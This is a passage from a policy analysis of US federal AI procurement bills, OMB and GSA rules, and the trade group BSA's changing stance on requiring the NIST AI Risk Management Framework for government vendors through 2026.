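Senators Gary Peters (D-Michigan) and Thom Tillis (R-North Carolina) introduced another bill on AI procurement on June 11, 2024. The *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024) would have barred an agency from buying AI for a high-risk use unless the contract required the vendor to report harmful incidents and explain their causes, keep government data separate from other data, accept continuing tests, and supply documents on request. The incidents included disruption of critical infrastructure and the denial of a benefit to someone who qualified for it. The bill therefore covered AI that operates a dam's floodgates, which BSA's definition of high risk did not obviously include.

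The AI RMF had a smaller role than in the Act. Each high-risk contract would have let the agency suspend its use of a system if the vendor did not comply with the latest version of the framework, starting 180 days after NIST published that version. An agency would have had trouble using this power because the framework sets no minimum standard for compliance. The Act handled this better by directing NIST to write separate standards for suppliers.

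The bill limited its contract terms to high-risk uses, which brought it closer than the Act to what BSA usually asked for. But *Committee Passes Peters and Tillis Bipartisan Bill*, from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, does not list BSA among the bill's supporters. It does list IBM, a BSA member, and IEEE-USA, which had also endorsed the Act.

The committee approved the bill and sent it to the full Senate, which did not pass it before the Congress ended. It had taken no action on the Act. Peters chaired the committee, while neither Moran nor Warner was a member, and that probably influenced the committee more than any difference between the texts.

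### The Act's return in 2026

Lieu revived the idea twice in 2026. On April 27, he and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led the House's AI task force with him, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, a package of more than 20 earlier proposals. One aim of the package is "consistent adoption of risk-management frameworks," according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Section 301 of the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) contains what remains of the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act.

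| Provision of the 2023–24 Act | In section 301 of the 2026 package? |
|---|---|
| NIST guidance on using the AI RMF | Yes, but with no deadline |
| Minimum requirements for agency profiles | Yes |
| Profiles for small businesses | Yes |
| Recommended training for agencies that buy AI | Yes |
| Standards for testing AI purchases | Yes, if Congress funds a study first |
| NIST review of every test of an AI purchase | No |
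| Supplier attestation | No |
| OMB order to agencies to use the AI RMF | No |
| Contract language, with access to data and models | No |
| Federal procurement regulations | No |
| Initiative to lend AI experts to agencies | No |

Like the Act's 2026 version, Section 301 would have NIST write minimum requirements, which the Secretary of Commerce could make compulsory for federal systems once NIST's director judged them ready. Section 301 would not directly order anyone to use the AI RMF. Agencies would have to ensure that their AI met NIST's requirements, so they would presumably demand the same of their vendors. NIST would also write requirements, absent from the original Act, for labeling images, text and other content that agencies and their contractors generate with AI.

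The provision in the package closest to the original mandate would require the Secretary of Energy to review the department's policies on AI risk and, where necessary, issue new ones consistent with the AI RMF. The package's sections on research and federal standards give no other department such a duty.

The package changes the definition of an AI system to exclude a "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor. BSA's members would probably welcome this change. The exception would probably cover a video-calling program with a noise filter.

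They may be less happy that each agency would appoint a chief AI officer to write a risk management plan, including a procedure for sorting the agency's AI uses by risk. Two agencies could therefore put the same software in different categories, the sort of inconsistency BSA complained about in 2023. Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* highlighted a provision for a council of these officers, which would help hold agencies accountable when AI they buy or use leads to flawed or biased decisions.

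Seventeen days later, Lieu introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026 with Nunn and Beyer. Molinaro, the fourth sponsor in 2024, had lost reelection. The bill's main section would amend the same part of the 2020 AI law as section 301 and start with nearly the same duty for NIST (U.S. Congress, 2026). Beyer called the bill "a natural starting point" for agencies, FedScoop reported. Lieu may have wanted a second chance at passage. According to the U.S. Congress record, the House sent the short bill only to the Science Committee, while the package went to seven committees.

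Neither bill has advanced since. LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) lists the package as pending before the Science Committee, with no action after the April referral, and there is no known committee vote on the shorter bill. Both will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them in its few remaining weeks.

In June 2026, meanwhile, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a different bill, the Great American AI Act. It has titles on the most advanced AI models, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but none on federal purchasing. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

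Few AI bills become law. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list that the law firm last updated in August, includes only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. That law deals with sexual images published without the subject's consent.

### OMB's instructions to agencies

Without a statute, agencies have followed OMB's instructions. OMB issued its final memorandum on using AI, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024. Like the draft, it required agencies to have chief AI officers and to follow minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety, including an impact assessment, testing in realistic conditions and continued monitoring. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to bring these systems into compliance or stop using them. That was four months longer than the draft had allowed, which gave BSA some of the extra time it had asked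 for. BSA had also wanted the AI RMF to be a common basis for every agency, but OMB only encouraged agencies to draw on it for additional practices.

A second memorandum, M-24-18, covered buying AI and was issued in September 2024. It directed agencies to obtain documentation from vendors and to include requirements for testing and incident reporting in contracts for AI that affected rights or safety. It did not make the AI RMF a condition of those contracts.

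President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. OMB replaced both memoranda on April 3, less than two weeks after the buying rules began to apply to new solicitations.

OMB's new memorandum on using AI, M-25-21, has a single category of "high-impact" AI, which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. Software that screens applications for disability benefits would probably fall into it. Agencies had a year to apply minimum practices to such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal. The companion memorandum on buying it, M-25-22, tells agencies to favor American AI, avoid dependence on one vendor and stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without permission. Neither memorandum requires agencies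 or vendors to follow the AI RMF.

BSA argued in 2023 that only Congress could make lasting rules, and the fate of M-24-18 supports that argument. But much of M-24-10 survived the change of president, including the chief AI officers and the extra precautions for consequential uses. A statute would not have guaranteed stability either, since NIST can rewrite the framework under any president.

### The contract clause proposed in 2026

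The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that federal agencies can buy from. In 2026 it proposed a standard AI clause for these contracts, "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, was among the critics and set out its objections that April in *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause* (Richards, 2026).

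As Richards describes it, the clause would let the government own the data that goes into and comes out of an AI system, and give it a license to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose." Contractors could not use foreign AI, and would have to keep detailed records, let the government audit their systems, and provide data in formats that another vendor could use. The main contractor would be responsible for the compliance of every company whose AI it relied on. The clause also refers to "ideological dogmas," a phrase from Trump's July 2025 executive order on the AI that agencies buy.

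Richards complained that all this would apply to ordinary accounting and personnel software with a few AI features. The Chamber wanted GSA to exclude such products, along with AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing the work, as OMB had done in M-25-22. It also warned that contractors might lose the rights to models they had adapted for an agency. The Chamber had an interest in reading the clause as broadly as possible. Its claim that the rules on data formats amount to a "de facto ban" on modern online software may be exaggerated, but a vendor would have good reason to worry about a clause that could be read that way.

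The Chamber asked GSA to align the clause with existing frameworks and named FedRAMP, but its letter does not mention the AI RMF. The AI RMF therefore probably has little or no role in the clause.

Many of the complaints resemble Goodloe's from 2023 about uncoordinated rules. The Act might have reduced the demand for a clause like GSA's by providing standard terms, but it would not have stopped GSA from adding its own. The Act's provision on access to data and models could have been as intrusive as GSA's clause. No final version of that clause has appeared.

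### What BSA asked for in 2026

On February 12, 2026, BSA and nine other trade groups wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, asking him to preserve the framework's core structure and functions, according to BSA's *Industry Groups* (2026). His department was preparing what the groups called "targeted modifications" to match the administration's AI agenda. The groups, which included the American Bankers Association and the Information Technology Industry Council, said the framework works because it is "robust, flexible, voluntary, and risk-based."

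The groups had a practical reason for the request, since companies had "invested heavily" in putting the framework into practice. A company that has organized its policies and records around the four functions would have to redo much of that work if NIST reorganized them, but far less if NIST only deleted references to climate change or diversity.

NIST does not appear to have published the revised framework by early December 2026, so the letter's effect is unknown. FedScoop reported that NIST announced in April that it was developing a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. That profile would not change the framework.

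BSA's later statements on legislation are mostly about other subjects. In June, BSA (2026) called the Great American AI Act "a credible and substantive effort." Craig Albright praised the bill's provisions on research, the workforce and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's unit for testing AI. Albright also wanted to discuss its auditing and reporting requirements. The statement does not mention federal purchasing.

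On July 10, BSA (2026) sent the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee a letter with seven priorities for AI legislation. Shaundra Watson, who wrote BSA's July 2023 post, signed it. BSA did not ask for a procurement mandate or mention the framework in the letter. The most closely related measures it supported were the development of standards and best practices and a permanent legal basis for NIST's testing center.

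This is only weak evidence that BSA changed its mind. The Commerce Committee oversees NIST, but the Act went to the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which handles federal contracting. BSA has not publicly withdrawn its earlier request, and no BSA statement on either of Lieu's 2026 bills has been found.

The letter shows a change in what BSA wanted for private companies. It does not repeat Goodloe's 2023 request for mandatory impact assessments and public certification. BSA now opposed making companies routinely report nonpublic information to regulators, and it wanted a national standard that would override corresponding state laws. It still opposed rules for every use of AI, but its examples of riskier uses included operating critical infrastructure as well as making decisions about individuals.

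### Voluntary for business, mandatory for contractors

BSA asked for a federal procurement mandate in 2023 and for a voluntary framework in 2026. The two requests are compatible in principle, because a buyer can require a voluntary standard in its contracts and a seller that dislikes the requirement can look for other customers. NIST's cybersecurity framework, for example, is already mandatory for federal agencies and voluntary for companies.

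In practice, many BSA members could not keep their federal and commercial work separate, since companies often apply the processes they adopt for federal contracts to their commercial customers as well. Leaving the government market to avoid the framework would be costly for a large federal vendor.

Flexibility is harder to reconcile with a mandate, because a contract condition needs requirements that someone can check, and the ten trade groups valued the framework because companies can adapt it. If NIST wrote those requirements into the framework, voluntary users would lose some of the flexibility the groups asked Lutnick to protect. NIST could avoid this by keeping the framework general and writing separate binding standards for government systems, as it did for cybersecurity. Both of Lieu's 2026 bills take that approach, so they fit BSA's February request better than the original Act did.

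A mandate would also make each revision of the framework matter more. A company that dislikes NIST's next version can keep using the 2023 version, but the original Act would not have let a federal vendor do so. The February letter does not include this argument, but the argument would give BSA a good reason, until NIST finishes the revision, to stress that the framework is voluntary.
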